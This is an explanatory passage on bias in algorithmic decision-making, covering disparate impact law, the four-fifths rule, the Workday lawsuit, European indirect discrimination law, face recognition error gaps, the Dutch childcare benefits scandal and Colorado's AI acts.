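In their 2021 article "Algorithmic reparation", Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang criticise research on fair machine learning for assuming that society is a meritocracy, spoiled only by prejudiced individuals and faulty statistics. They assume instead that discrimination is entrenched. They want designers to do much more than remove useless barriers, and to build systems that actively counteract discrimination.

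Davis, Williams and Yang use the example of a recruitment tool that Amazon developed in 2014, as Johnson (2023) explains in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*. Amazon removed markers of identity, hoping to avoid bias against women. But the tool learned from ten years of employment data in a male-dominated industry, and it lowered an applicant's score for any sign that she was a woman. Davis, Williams and Yang would instead have made gender a primary variable. The tool could then have raised the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants and perhaps lowered scores linked to stereotypical white masculinity, with further corrections for race, age and disability.

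This proposal combines two adjustments with different justifications. Suppose past managers rated women ten points too low for the same work. Adding ten points to a woman's predicted rating makes the prediction more accurate, much as the car insurer in the earlier example needed to know a driver's race to price aggressiveness correctly. Adding another ten compensates her for other wrongs, and the men who lose out may have had no part in them. An advocate of equal treatment could accept the correction and reject the compensation. In practice it would be hard to tell how much of an adjustment was correction, because Amazon's records held only the decisions of the people whose judgement was in doubt.

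Reparation would also face legal trouble in the United States, where federal law has since 1991 prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. Johnson objects that reweighting applicants does not go far enough, because it leaves the distribution of power and opportunity in the technology industry unchanged.

### Disparate impact as a procedure

Disparate impact law is more modest than reparation. It treats a gap as a reason to ask for an explanation, and sets out who must prove what. In 1991, Congress wrote the procedure into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act.

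A rejected applicant must identify a specific employment practice and show that it disadvantages people of one race, colour, religion, sex or national origin more than others. An imbalance in the workforce is not enough by itself. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the other jobs. The Supreme Court told them to identify the hiring practices responsible. If the elements of a process cannot be separated for analysis, the statute lets an applicant challenge the process as a whole. That exception could matter for software that combines thousands of variables into one score.

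The employer then has to demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". In *Wards Cove*, the Court had left the burden of persuasion with the workers, but Congress moved it to the employer.

Even a justified practice is unlawful if the applicant can show that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would work equally well and have less impact.

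The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978, describe three ways an employer can prove that a test relates to the job. The employer can show that scores predict important elements of work behaviour, that the test covers a representative sample of the work, or that it measures a trait the job needs. Prediction is the natural choice for an AI tool, but it can be the least reassuring, because a model trained on managers' ratings will usually predict those ratings. If the managers were prejudiced, the model may still look valid because it is tested against the same flawed measure it was trained to predict. The hospital software looked excellent for the same reason when testers compared it with spending.

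### The four-fifths rule and the lender

The Guidelines also contain a rule of thumb, the **four-fifths rule**, for deciding when a gap is large enough to matter. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from employment law, but the same arithmetic works for loans.

The lender from the earlier example approves 64 of 100 applicants in group A and 32 of 100 in group B. The selection ratio is 32/64 = 0.5, well below 0.8. To reach 0.8 without changing anything for group A, the lender would need to approve 52 people in group B (0.8 × 64 = 51.2), 20 more than now. Only six of the 68 people it refused in group B would have repaid, so at least 14 of the 20 new loans would end in default.

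| | Group A | Group B now | Group B, best case | Group B, new borrowers picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 64 | 32 | 52 | 52 |
| Repay | 48 | 24 | 30 | about 26 |
| Default | 16 | 8 | 22 | about 26 |
| Ratio to A's selection rate | | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Repayment rate among approved | 75% | 75% | 58% | about 50% |

The goal is appealing because it would give loans to the six applicants who would have repaid but whom the lender now turns away. Some might use the loan to start a business or buy a home that their parents could not. If past refusals caused group B's low repayment rate, lending more to the group may eventually raise the rate.

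If a default loses as much as a repaid loan earns, the lender's profit across both groups falls from 48 units to 40 in the best case, and to about 32 if it has to pick at random. At least 14 of the new borrowers are also harmed, because they take on a debt they fail to repay and damage their credit records. The lender could also reach 0.8 by approving only 40 people in group A, but that would help nobody in group B.

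Even a lender that could predict repayment perfectly would fail the four-fifths rule here. It would approve only the 60 people in group A and the 30 in group B who would repay, for a ratio of 0.5. The ratio alone therefore can't show that a lender has misjudged anyone. It can show that the two groups are in very different circumstances, or that the available loans suit one group better than the other. More of group B might be able to repay a smaller or cheaper loan.

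Disparate impact law would not necessarily require 52 approvals. The lender could justify its score by showing that it predicts repayment. A critic might then propose that the lender also use rent records. Suppose many people in group B have never had a credit card but have always paid their rent, and these records would identify the six good borrowers the lender missed. Using them would raise approvals in group B to 38 and the ratio to 0.59, without adding any defaults. The ratio would still be far below four-fifths, but the lender would have removed the part of the gap it had no reason to keep. If the records also identified the 12 good borrowers it missed in group A, more creditworthy people would get loans, but the ratio would return to 38/76 = 0.5.

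The four-fifths rule has other weaknesses. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 90% of another passes with a ratio of 0.92, although it refuses the second group five times as often. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) mentions Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass an audit in the aggregate and still systematically screen out members of some groups. A tool that favours men for engineering jobs and women for clerical ones might show no gap when results for all jobs are pooled. The rule is useful for deciding where to look, but a company that treats 0.8 as the goal may issue bad loans to reach it, or stop searching for better practices once it has.

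### The American dispute over disparate impact

The Trump administration regards the whole procedure as a source of discrimination. An April 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Justice Department removed the doctrine from some of its civil rights rules in December 2025. The Education Department did the same in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and now treats a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional.

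The fullest legal argument is the opinion that the Office of Legal Counsel sent to the EEOC on 9 June 2026. The Office reasons that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that fears a lawsuit over its hiring numbers will adjust them, which it can only do by making decisions because of race. The Office concludes that since the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the government may not push employers to do so on its behalf.

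The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The department feared it would be liable for the disparity, so it threw out the results, and candidates who had earned promotions did not get them. The Supreme Court ruled that the department had discriminated against these candidates, because the department lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

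The Office does not conclude that Title VII itself is void. It proposes to save the statute by reading disparate impact as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, with three limits:

- An employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high school graduation requirements count as job-related unless the applicant can show otherwise.
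- The applicant must prove that the specific practice caused the gap, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
- The applicant must identify an alternative that has less impact and is equally effective, taking its cost and other burdens into account.

Under the last limit, the lender could decline to use rent records if they cost money to buy and process, and the six good borrowers in group B would still be refused loans.

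Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, law professors at Washington University in St. Louis and Columbia, published a reply in November. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the statute does not require racial proportionality. They say the Office mischaracterises how the procedure works, offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions that apply and uphold the doctrine.

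The lending example supports Kim and Johnson on proportionality, because a lender that followed the procedure faithfully could stop at 38 approvals. The Office worries about a lender that skips the procedure and quietly approves 52 people to avoid a lawsuit. *Ricci* shows that this can happen, but not that it happens often, and the existing ban on disparate treatment was enough to protect the firefighters in that case.

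The Office's reading is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court struck down requirements for a high school diploma and a general intelligence test. The Office now presumes that requirements of this kind are job-related. It answers that Duke Power's history suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court accepted the lower courts' finding that Duke Power had no such intent and still ruled for the Black workers. A presumption in the employer's favour also seems at odds with a statute that requires the employer to "demonstrate" business necessity. The Office has a stronger practical point about the Guidelines, which list 34 essential items for documenting a study of whether a test predicts job performance, a list few small employers could complete.

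The Office's opinion holds that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An engineer who retrains a hiring model to narrow a racial gap has roughly that purpose, whichever technique they use. Yet the Office also expects an employer to lose its case if it refuses an equally effective practice with less impact, and an employer can't compare the impact of two models without looking at their results by race. An engineer can perhaps satisfy both demands by searching for a more accurate model and choosing the one with the smaller gap only when the models are otherwise equal, but no court has settled which efforts to narrow a gap are lawful.

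For now the opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. It does not amend Title VII, and private and state-law claims remain possible, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest Operations after the executive order, and Colorado has its own laws on automated decisions.

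The EEOC is withdrawing its guidance. It rescinded its guidelines on affirmative action on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. A proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, went to the White House for review the same month, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Seyfarth notes that existing requirements stay in effect until the EEOC acts. The federal government's personnel office has already dropped the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, although NT Lakis expects this to have little practical effect on private employers.

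Another proposal could make gaps harder to find. On 21 July the EEOC voted to propose ending the demographic reports that private employers with 100 or more workers have filed for decades (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026). These reports count employees, not applicants, so they can't prove that a screening tool is biased. But an unusual demographic mix in a workforce is often the first sign that a hiring process should be examined.

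### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known test of disparate impact law against AI is a private lawsuit that does not depend on the EEOC. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and that all of them rejected him. Some rejections arrived within hours, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that the software could have used the college as a proxy for race.

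Mobley's legal theory in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* is disparate impact. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to go ahead. She rejected the claim that Workday discriminated intentionally, but accepted that it could be liable as an "agent" of the employers that license its tools, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024). This matters for mitigation because one vendor's design choice can affect applicants at thousands of companies that did not build the model.

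In May 2025 Lin conditionally certified a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley only had to meet a low bar for this, which he did by alleging that the use of Workday's recommendation system was a unified policy. Sellers reports that in June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software treats gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability. She also allowed claims under California law from applicants in other states, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. On 14 September the plaintiffs asked her to certify the race, sex, age and disability claims as class actions.

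Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's argument that it makes no hiring decisions and that its customers turn on and configure the three disputed features. Workday also argues that there is no evidence the software ever scored the vast majority of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged contain no ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

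Workday also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applicants are rejected or hear nothing whether or not a tool is biased. According to Columbus' BIN 1230, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. A proper test would compare each employer's selection rates by group with each feature on and off. The missing age data show how hard the opening stage of a disparate impact claim can be, even for plaintiffs with access to a company's records.

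The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion poses a limited threat to the case. Lin does not have to follow it, and it expressly excludes age claims, reasoning that age distinctions are not as constitutionally suspect as racial ones. But the race and sex claims would be at risk if courts adopted the Office's reading. The plaintiffs would find it hard to argue that one of the disputed features, which compares a résumé with a job posting, has no plausible connection with the job.

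### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law pursues a similar goal with a different test. It prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Claimants do not have to prove intent. The law has no four-fifths rule, and because it covers disadvantages that a rule *would* cause, claimants may not need statistics on actual applicants.

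The two systems also treat alternatives differently, and on paper European law is stricter on companies. An American applicant has to find a less discriminatory practice and prove that it works equally well. In Europe, the company has to show that its own practice is necessary, which is difficult if a less discriminatory one would have worked. The lender in the example would have to explain why it ignored rent records, while an American lender could wait for someone to suggest them.

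Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) can apply to automated decisions, but it can offer little protection in practice. The Act dates from 2006 and covers race and ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual identity. *Das Allgemeine Gleichbehandlungsgesetz und der Schutz vor Diskriminierung durch algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme* (Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh, 2023), a legal opinion for the federal anti-discrimination agency, examines how far the Act protects people from discrimination by algorithms. The research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch (2022) describes a credit-scoring case in the state of Hesse in which advisers suspected that a woman had suffered unlawful discrimination. It also found the origins of bad scores so opaque that people could do almost nothing about them.

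Another gap in legal protection affects lending. For several traits, including sex and age, the Act's rules on everyday contracts mainly cover mass transactions, which a company typically makes on the same terms with anyone. The more closely an algorithm tailors a loan to the individual, the more easily a bank can argue that the loan is not a mass transaction, so a more sophisticated model could leave applicants with less protection.

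Germany is now reforming the Act, but critics argue that the draft doesn't address these problems. The civil rights organisation GFF (2026) welcomed measures such as a new conciliation body, but complained that the draft does nothing about systemic weaknesses beyond the changes needed to comply with EU directives. A paper before the Bundestag, the German parliament, calls for giving associations the right to challenge structural disadvantages in court. This right would be well suited to cases about algorithms, because a gap between groups appears only across many decisions and a rejected applicant seldom sees more than one.

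Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) object in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* that the draft does not address algorithmic discrimination. One of their examples is a delivery company that locked a Black rider out of his work account because its identity check did not recognise his face. Facial recognition software makes more mistakes with groups that are rare in its training data, so the check is a neutral rule with unequal effects. The ban on indirect discrimination should in principle protect the rider. German courts shift the burden of proof to the company once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, but the rider knows only that the camera failed to recognise him. The company or its supplier has the error rates for other riders.

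## Equal accuracy: a system that works as well for everyone

The delivery rider needed a camera that recognised him as reliably as it recognised other riders, rather than a larger share of anything. Some people think all bias mitigation should have this aim. In their view, a system is fair if it is equally accurate for every group, even if its results differ between groups.

If a clinic's software finds 90% of tumours in men and 70% in women, the clinic should find more of the women's tumours, which doesn't require a quota for how many women are diagnosed. The clinic also benefits, because missing a tumour is a failure by its own standards. People who oppose racial preferences and people who want equal results can both support this kind of fix. Engineers can also look for specific causes of the accuracy gap, such as missing photographs, poor lighting or wrong labels. The smile detector described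 earlier improved after training on more pictures of women.

Equal accuracy is most convincing as a goal when everyone agrees on the right answer. Face recognition is a good test of what it can achieve, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't.

### Face recognition since 2018

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) made unequal accuracy a public issue. It tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, a different task from identifying the person. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft, one of the companies tested, quickly improved its results for Black women by balancing its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and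 Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, examined 189 face recognition algorithms. Scientific American's *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias* reported that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one.

Errors have since become much rarer. In NIST's tests on pairs of good photographs, the error rate fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025, and the best system now misses about one true match in 800. Missed matches are also fairly even across groups, but false matches, in which the software mistakes two different people for the same person, are much more common for some groups than for others. Among the ten best systems, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. In the best system, it ranged from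 about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

A large ratio between two tiny error rates matters little to someone unlocking a phone, but it matters more in a criminal investigation, where the photograph is often poor and facial recognition software compares it with many faces. By March 2026 the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches, mostly of Black people. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail.

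The Federation of American Scientists suspects that large ratios on good photographs predict large gaps on bad ones. There is little direct evidence, because researchers lack large collections of poor images of known people. NIST's ratios may be too high, because it uses country of birth as a stand-in for race and because mislabelled visa photographs, which may be more common in some countries, are counted as false matches. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company estimates that the gap between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5, though a vendor has an interest in a low figure.

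Balancing the training data only partly fixes unequal accuracy. Western algorithms have done better on white faces and East Asian algorithms on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matters. But in some experiments, accuracy still differed between races and between men and women after the data was balanced. It is also hard to tell when data is balanced. One dataset contained equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the picture. Some causes lie outside the data, such as lighting that doesn't show the structure of a darker face.

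A system can become more accurate overall without becoming more equally accurate across groups. The Federation compared successive versions of leading companies' systems and found that some companies had sharply reduced the ratio between groups within two or three years. Others had not, and in some cases the ratio grew while overall accuracy improved.

### The British police database

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million photographs taken of people in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned. An officer submits an image of an unknown person, often from a security camera. The software gives each stored photograph a similarity score and returns those that score above a threshold.

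The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, carried out the test. According to its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the test used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. It included 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. In the table below, a hit means the software returned the right person, and a false match means it returned someone else when the right person was not in the database.

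| Person searched for | Hits, threshold 0.8 | False matches, threshold 0.8 | Hits, threshold 0.9 | False matches, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 98.7% | 0.04% | 91.3% | 0% |
| Asian | 99.4% | 4.0% | 97.9% | 0% |
| Black | 99.2% | 5.5% | 86.9% | 0% |
| White women | 98.6% | 0.1% | 92.1% | 0% |
| Black women | 99.4% | 9.9% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Black men | 98.9% | 0.4% | 83.0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software finds people about equally well in every group, but it falsely matches Black women about 100 times as often as it does white women. A vendor could call the software fair based on the first result alone. An audit that reported only one figure for Black people would not show how much of the problem concerns women.

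The risk of a false match falls on the stranger whose custody photograph comes up, not on the person in the submitted image. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity. At a threshold of 0.9 the false matches disappear, but the software misses more people, especially Black men. It is harder to say who is harmed by a missed match, since it may benefit a suspect at a victim's expense.

How errors are distributed across groups depends on whom police search for as well as on the software. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results as if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men made up 27% of the wrong faces at the top of the results but only about 7% of the arrests. White men made up 29% of the wrong faces and 69% of the arrests. These figures still assume a balanced database, which the real one may not be.

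Police have not disclosed the threshold they use, but the Home Office says the hit rate at that threshold is above 99%. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps are large. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. They reversed the decision a month later, after the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14% and forces complained of losing leads. In a statement published by DESIblitz, the chiefs' lead for the database defended the reversal as the way to "best protect the public from those who could cause harm".

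This episode complicates the claim that equal accuracy serves the operator as well as the public. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads police lost, because a potential match may be the wrong person. At a threshold of 0.7, the software returned somebody in about a third of the laboratory's searches for people who were not in the database. On the other hand, police often submit much worse images than the laboratory did, so a high threshold probably makes them miss a larger share of true matches than the seven percentage points lost in the test. How much the fairer setting hinders police depends on how many of the lost leads would have been correct, which the published figures don't show.

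Better software may remove the need to choose. The police use a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company has updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the new algorithm made no errors for any group across a range of thresholds, but that gaps between groups returned outside that range. At one strict setting, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

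The result supports the hope that good engineering can help one group without hurting another. However, the test photographs were sharp and mostly taken from the front. Police will also search a database about 100 times larger, which creates many more chances for a false match. The Home Office adds that police can change the settings later, so the equal accuracy found in the test may not last.

A parliamentary committee has asked whether forces outside the pilot still use the old algorithm, according to a letter published by UK Parliament. In November 2026 police inspectors found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, as Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports. In one false match, software confused Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, with another man of south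 Asian heritage, and police held Choudhury for close to 10 hours over a burglary in a city he had never visited, according to Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*.

The Home Office relies on trained staff to catch such mistakes, but the inspectors found that some investigators didn't know that a match is only a lead. Even careful staff can miss mistakes, because the software tends to confuse faces that people also confuse, and people are better at recognising faces of their own race.

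Higher accuracy is not always good for the people a system recognises. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex Police paused its live street cameras after a study found Black people "significantly more likely" to be identified than people of other ethnic groups. If those identifications were correct, the cameras were most accurate at recognising Black people, which made wanted Black people more likely to be caught than wanted white people.

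### Missed disease

In medicine, a missed case is often a more serious error than a false alarm. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested AI models that read chest X-rays, using five datasets from around the world. Compared with board-certified radiologists, the models consistently underdiagnosed disadvantaged groups, and the problem was worse for patients who belonged to more than one such group, such as Black women. The models' average performance rivals that of experts, so a hospital that looked only at the average would not see this disparity.

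Equal accuracy can conflict with equal treatment here, as it did with the diabetes model that underestimated Asian patients' risk because it ignored race.

### Accurate against which record?

Testers find errors by comparing a system's predictions with a record of what happened. For a face search, the record is the person's identity, which is seldom in doubt. For many other systems, the record is only a proxy for what people care about. If the record is more distorted for one group than another, a system can match it equally well for both groups and still treat one of them badly.

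The standard example is the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which automatically selected patients for extra help if their risk scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, even though the scores predicted spending, their intended target, about equally well for both groups. The disparity arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and time off work, and to weaker trust between Black patients and their doctors.

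Adding data to make this software more accurate would have made it better at predicting the wrong thing. A check for equal selection rates would also have missed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the people in the study and 17.7% of those selected, so by that measure the software seemed to favour them.

The rise from 17.7% to 46.5% reported earlier comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, and stopped when the next patients to be swapped were equally ill. This shows how large the disparity was, but a hospital can't expect the same result just from retraining its software. When the researchers trained new models on the same data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.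 They also worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost. With this target, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients fell by 84%.

Crime prediction has a similar problem. Courts and police have no record of undetected crimes, so a score such as COMPAS is tested against new arrests. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 20 of 100 residents commit a drug offence in a given year. Police patrol the northern neighbourhood heavily and arrest five of its offenders, but only two in the southern one. They arrest no innocent people.

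A model that gives every northerner a 5% risk and every southerner a 2% risk matches the arrest records exactly, but it is wrong about crime because people in both neighbourhoods offend at the same rate. A perfect model would identify all 20 offenders in each place. Judged by arrests, though, it would be right about only five of the 20 people it flags in the north and two of the 20 in the south. An auditor who trusted the arrest records would reject the perfect model as inaccurate and unfair to southerners, and approve the first model, whose predictions reflect where police patrol. If police then used the approved model to plan their patrols, they would make more arrests in the north, and the next year's records would seem to confirm the forecast.

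Collecting more arrest records would not reduce the distortion, because each new record comes from the same pattern of policing. Its size depends on the crime. Police usually discover drug possession by looking for it, while victims tend to report burglaries and shootings. Arrests for serious violence are therefore probably a better guide to offending than drug arrests, although they still depend on who calls the police and which cases the police solve.

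Arrest patterns also affect face recognition. The British database consists of photographs of people police have detained, and software tends to produce more false matches within a group with more photographs in the database. A group that police arrest too often will therefore face more false matches, even if the software tells all faces apart equally well.

### Two assumptions about the data

People who disagree about whether a system is biased often disagree about how its data relate to the people described. Fairness researchers have named two opposing assumptions. **"What you see is what you get"** means the data preserve the differences between people that matter for the decision. **"We're all equal"** means individuals may differ in what matters but groups are essentially alike, so any gap between groups in the data comes from how they were measured.

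In the lending example, the records show that 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay. Someone who makes the first assumption takes this gap as real. On this view, the lender should treat applicants with similar files alike and try to make fewer mistakes about each of them, and forcing equal approval rates would be unfair.

Now suppose the two groups are equally reliable, but past lenders quietly gave late payers in group A an extra month and recorded late payers in group B as defaults. Treating similar files alike would pass on the old favouritism, while equal approval rates would help undo it. No single rule is fair in both cases, because correcting for distorted records introduces a bias if the records were accurate.

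Equal accuracy depends on the first assumption, at least for outcomes, because counting errors means treating the recorded outcome as the truth. A designer can still distrust the inputs. For example, a lender might trust its records of who repaid but doubt its credit histories, so it could add rent records and check whether its errors became more equal. If the repayment records are distorted, this check could mislead the lender.

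The second assumption also has a moral version. A college might accept that students from poor districts have learned less, but believe that they shouldn't lose out because of schools they did not choose. It would then admit students as if the groups were equally prepared. Better measurement cannot settle whether the college is right, because that depends on what people should be held responsible for.

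The factual versions are easier to test. An auditor needs a second measure that is closer to the quality of interest and doesn't share the first measure's faults. Obermeyer and colleagues compared spending with diagnoses and laboratory results, and found that both assumptions were false. Spending was a poor guide to illness, and the two groups weren't equally ill. If the hospital had equalised selection rates, Black patients would have received about 12% of the places, fewer than the flawed software gave them.

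An employer that suspects its managers' ratings are biased can ask other assessors to judge the same work without knowing who did it. If the gap between men's and women's ratings shrinks, the managers probably caused part of it. For crime, researchers can compare arrest records with surveys that ask people about offences they have committed or suffered. A gap between groups that is large in arrest records and small in surveys suggests unequal policing, although some groups may hide their own offences more than others.

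A lender can go further by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and treating late payers in both groups the same way. Some of these borrowers will default, which costs the lender money, but the results show whether it has been misjudging one group more than the other. A court can't release defendants at random, but because some judges are more lenient than others, researchers can follow released defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained. They would still learn only who was arrested again, and would need other evidence to find out who had committed a crime.

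## Protecting each individual: notice, reasons, appeal and privacy

The lender in the earlier example approves 80% of the people in each group who would repay, so by that measure it is equally accurate for both. It still refuses 18 people who would have repaid. A lender can equalize error rates without telling any of them why they were refused or giving them a way to get the loan.

Some people think bias mitigation should protect each person as well as each group. A lender, for example, should tell a loan applicant that software helped decide her case and give her the reasons for the decision. She should be able to correct wrong information about herself and reach a person with the power to change the decision. The lender should collect only the personal data it needs and keep that data private.

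The best argument for this view is that a system can have perfect group statistics and still ruin someone by mistake. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly accuses one in a thousand claimants of fraud in every group. The agency passes any comparison of error rates, but an accused claimant may lose her home. How badly the mistake hurts her depends largely on whether she can find out why she was accused and correct the error. The harm may be brief if she can see the faulty record and have it fixed within a week, but if nobody will tell her what she is supposed to have done, she may spend years repaying money she was entitled to.

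### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Early estimates put the number at 26,000, and the government later recognised well over 30,000 as victims. The authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid part of the childcare bill, which left many families owing tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

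From 2013 the authority used a risk model to choose which applications its officials should check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored high. The parents knew even less, and some who asked for their files got pages almost entirely blacked out.

The scandal was also a failure of privacy. The authority should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for about 1.4 million people. In 2021 the Dutch data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for keeping these records and for using nationality to look for fraud.

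The model used nationality, so the scandal involved bias against groups as well as bad treatment of individuals. But without nationality in the model, a parent who had forgotten a signature would still have had to repay the full year's benefit.

The scandal also complicates the case for individual rights. The parents already had a right to object and go to court, but an appeal does little if the person hearing it applies the same harsh rule. For years the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's view that the law required it to reclaim everything, and it changed its mind only in October 2019.

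### Colorado's two AI acts

Colorado tried to protect both individuals and groups in one law, then dropped most of the protection for groups. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was the first broad American state law on AI in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. It required companies to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. This definition covered neutral rules with unequal effects as well as deliberate discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to National Law Review.

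Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026 and then replaced the act. The Senate passed the new version by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. The new act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The table compares what the two acts require of a company that uses AI to make such decisions.

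| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks | No new duty, but existing discrimination law still applies |
| Testing | Impact assessment and review for discrimination at least once a year | None |
| Reporting | Tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Notice before the decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
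| Explanation after a bad outcome | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the types and sources of data | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the system's role, with details of the data on request |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human involvement | Appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
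| Small companies | Many with fewer than 50 employees exempt from testing | No exemption by size |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation until 2030 |

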